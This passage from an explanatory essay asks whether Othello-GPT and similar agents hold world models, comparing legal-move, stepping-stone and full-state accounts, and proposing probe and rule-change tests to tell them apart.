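Success at long tasks shows much more about an agent's model of the world than success at one-step tasks. For an agent with $n = 100$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\phi$ is about 0.055. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the chance of an error above about 0.105 is at most 2.8 per cent. For an agent that can do only one-step tasks, even perfectly, $\phi$ is at least 0.5, so the theorem gives very little information about what that agent knows.

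The theorem doesn't apply directly to Othello-GPT, which receives no goals and chooses no actions to reach them. The theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. That is impossible in Othello, where discs never leave the board, and in chess, where pawns never move backwards. Most importantly, the partial world model predicts where actions lead, while the list of affordances only specifies which actions the model covers.

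Their experiments divide the work in the same way. A language model predicted how a simulated robot arm would move blocks closer together, and a search used those predictions to choose actions. In one version, a language model also proposed which actions were possible, and the search considered only those.

| Three blocks | Search score | Simulations before a reward | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
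| All actions | 0.0 | None within the limit of 4 | More than 10 |
| Actions proposed by the language model | 3.75 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Actions known to be possible | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2 |

The restricted search worked better on average, but over only four runs of a simple task. In a separate test, the search failed badly when the list of possible actions was wrong, even though the researchers had replaced the language model's predictions with a perfect simulator. An accurate list can make a world model much more useful, but the search still needs predictions of what each action will do.

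Choosing from a short list of actions can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, random search needs 100,000 attempts on average with ten actions to choose from at each step, but only 243 with three. If the list leaves out an action that the task requires, however, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues also prove that a search which sometimes tries actions outside the list can avoid this risk and keep most of the reduction.

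### Understanding one property at a time

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether a network understands two particular properties of Othello, the set of legal next moves and the state of the board, rather than whether it understands the game as a whole. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising examples, stable conventions connect that model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. Understanding comes in degrees.

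Under one of Freeborn's tests for memorisation, a system that has learned a property should keep giving the same answer when something irrelevant to that property changes. The choice of property matters because it determines which changes are irrelevant. Changing square 4 of P from O to X doesn't affect the legal moves, so a network that has learned the legal moves should give the same answer for both boards. If the property is the board itself, the change is relevant, and the network should give different answers.

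Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT understands both the game and the state of the board. The account's conditions support this more clearly for the legal moves than for the board. They require the system to derive the property through a fixed procedure that is part of its normal operation, which excludes a researcher's probe. Othello-GPT outputs probabilities for moves, not a description of the board. The interventions support the view that the network derives the legal moves from an internal model of the board. But on that view, the board is a means of understanding the legal moves, which is the stepping-stone answer.

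### What each answer predicts

The three candidate answers imply different things about what a trained model can do beyond its original task. Suppose researchers fine-tune it to predict which player is ahead. A model that encodes only the legal moves can't distinguish P from R, although O leads in P and the players are level in R. It would have to learn to track the discs almost from scratch. On the stepping-stone answer, the model already computes a board, so it should learn faster, but make more mistakes about discs that don't affect the legal moves. On the full-state answer, it should be as accurate about those discs as about the rest. The number of examples the model needs also depends on how strongly its activations represent each disc.

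Different rule changes can separate different answers. If a move had to enclose at least two discs, square 1 would remain legal in P and R but become illegal in Q. All three positions have the same legal moves under the old rule, so those moves can't determine the new ones. A model that already computes the relevant discs would only have to relearn the step from the board to the moves. To separate the stepping-stone and full-state answers, the new rule must make neglected discs matter. For example, if only a player with fewer discs could move, square 1 would be legal in P and illegal in R.

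A new rule for flipping discs would be harder to adapt to under all three answers. Even a model with a perfect representation of the current board would compute the next board by the old rule. *MetaOthello* showed that one network can learn two flipping rules, but it trained the network on both from the start, so it doesn't show how easily a model trained on one rule can switch to another.

| Test | Legal-move answer | Stepping-stone answer | Full-state answer |
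|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead? | Can't tell P from R without new learning | Learns faster, but with more errors on discs that don't affect legality | Learns from an accurate board and can tell P from R |
| Moves must enclose at least two discs | Has to relearn how the discs determine the moves | Relearns mainly the last step | Relearns mainly the last step |
| Only the player with fewer discs may move | Has to learn to count discs it did not encode | Makes errors where neglected discs decide the count | Relearns mainly the last step |
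| Discs flip by a new rule | Has to relearn | Has to relearn how moves change the board | Has to relearn how moves change the board |
| A random legal move interrupts play | Continues legally only if it can work out the next legal moves from the whole history | Continues legally if the relevant discs are right | Continues legally if the board is right and the model uses it |
| A probe reads the board | No better than a guess from the legal moves and other simple facts | Good in the middle layers, better on discs that affect legality | Good on every disc in at least one layer |

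The detour test is the least specific of these tests. A model that carried forward only the set of legal moves would soon fail, but a transformer can reread the whole game, so one that encodes only the legal moves could also pass. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since the model may never have seen positions like those after the detour. The shortest-path street models often failed after detours even though probes could find the taxi's location.

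A probe gives more direct evidence of what a model encodes but doesn't show that the model can use it, as with the boards that probes can read from chess models. The new questions and changed rules test whether a model can use the relevant information, but they also measure how easily fine-tuning can find it.

### Does a legal-move representation count as a world model?

There is a reasonable case for calling a representation of the legal moves a world model. Whether a move is legal is a fact about the position, and no simple pattern in the move list determines it. A network that gets the legal moves right in new games must be sensitive to how discs enclose one another. In their maze study, Spies and colleagues require a world model to preserve only as much structure as the task needs, and to have a causal role in the system's behaviour. A representation of the legal moves could meet both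 conditions when the task is to predict a single move in a random game.

The main argument against counting a legal-move representation as a world model is that the legal moves don't determine what comes next. Li, Cao and Cheung expect a world model to estimate facts that the input doesn't directly show and to support predictions of future states. A legal-move representation meets the first requirement in a limited way but not the second, since P and Q have the same legal moves but lead to different replies. By this standard, a world model should be able to produce the set of legal moves, but representing only that set isn't enough to count as one.

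Recovering the full board with a probe is not enough to show that a network has a pragmatic world model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration of a world model inside a language model, because linear probes recover the board with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Under Mitchell's stricter working definition in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a world model should capture something causal and abstract, be relevant to the system's tasks and take little effort to use. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation affects its predictions, but does not think anyone has shown that it is abstract or easy to use. For example, if the network relies on many rules for particular squares, it may have no easy way to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

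Mitchell also suggests asking which questions a world model should be able to answer. The legal-move set is enough to determine which moves are legal now, but determining which moves will be legal after any continuation requires the minimal state. Questions about the score can require the full board. The minimal state therefore fits the idea of a pragmatic world model better than the legal-move set. It keeps every disc that can affect a later move, such as the one on square 3 of P, and can drop the rest.

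For a transformer, this standard applies more naturally to the whole system than to a single vector, because the model can reread the move list instead of carrying the minimal state forward.
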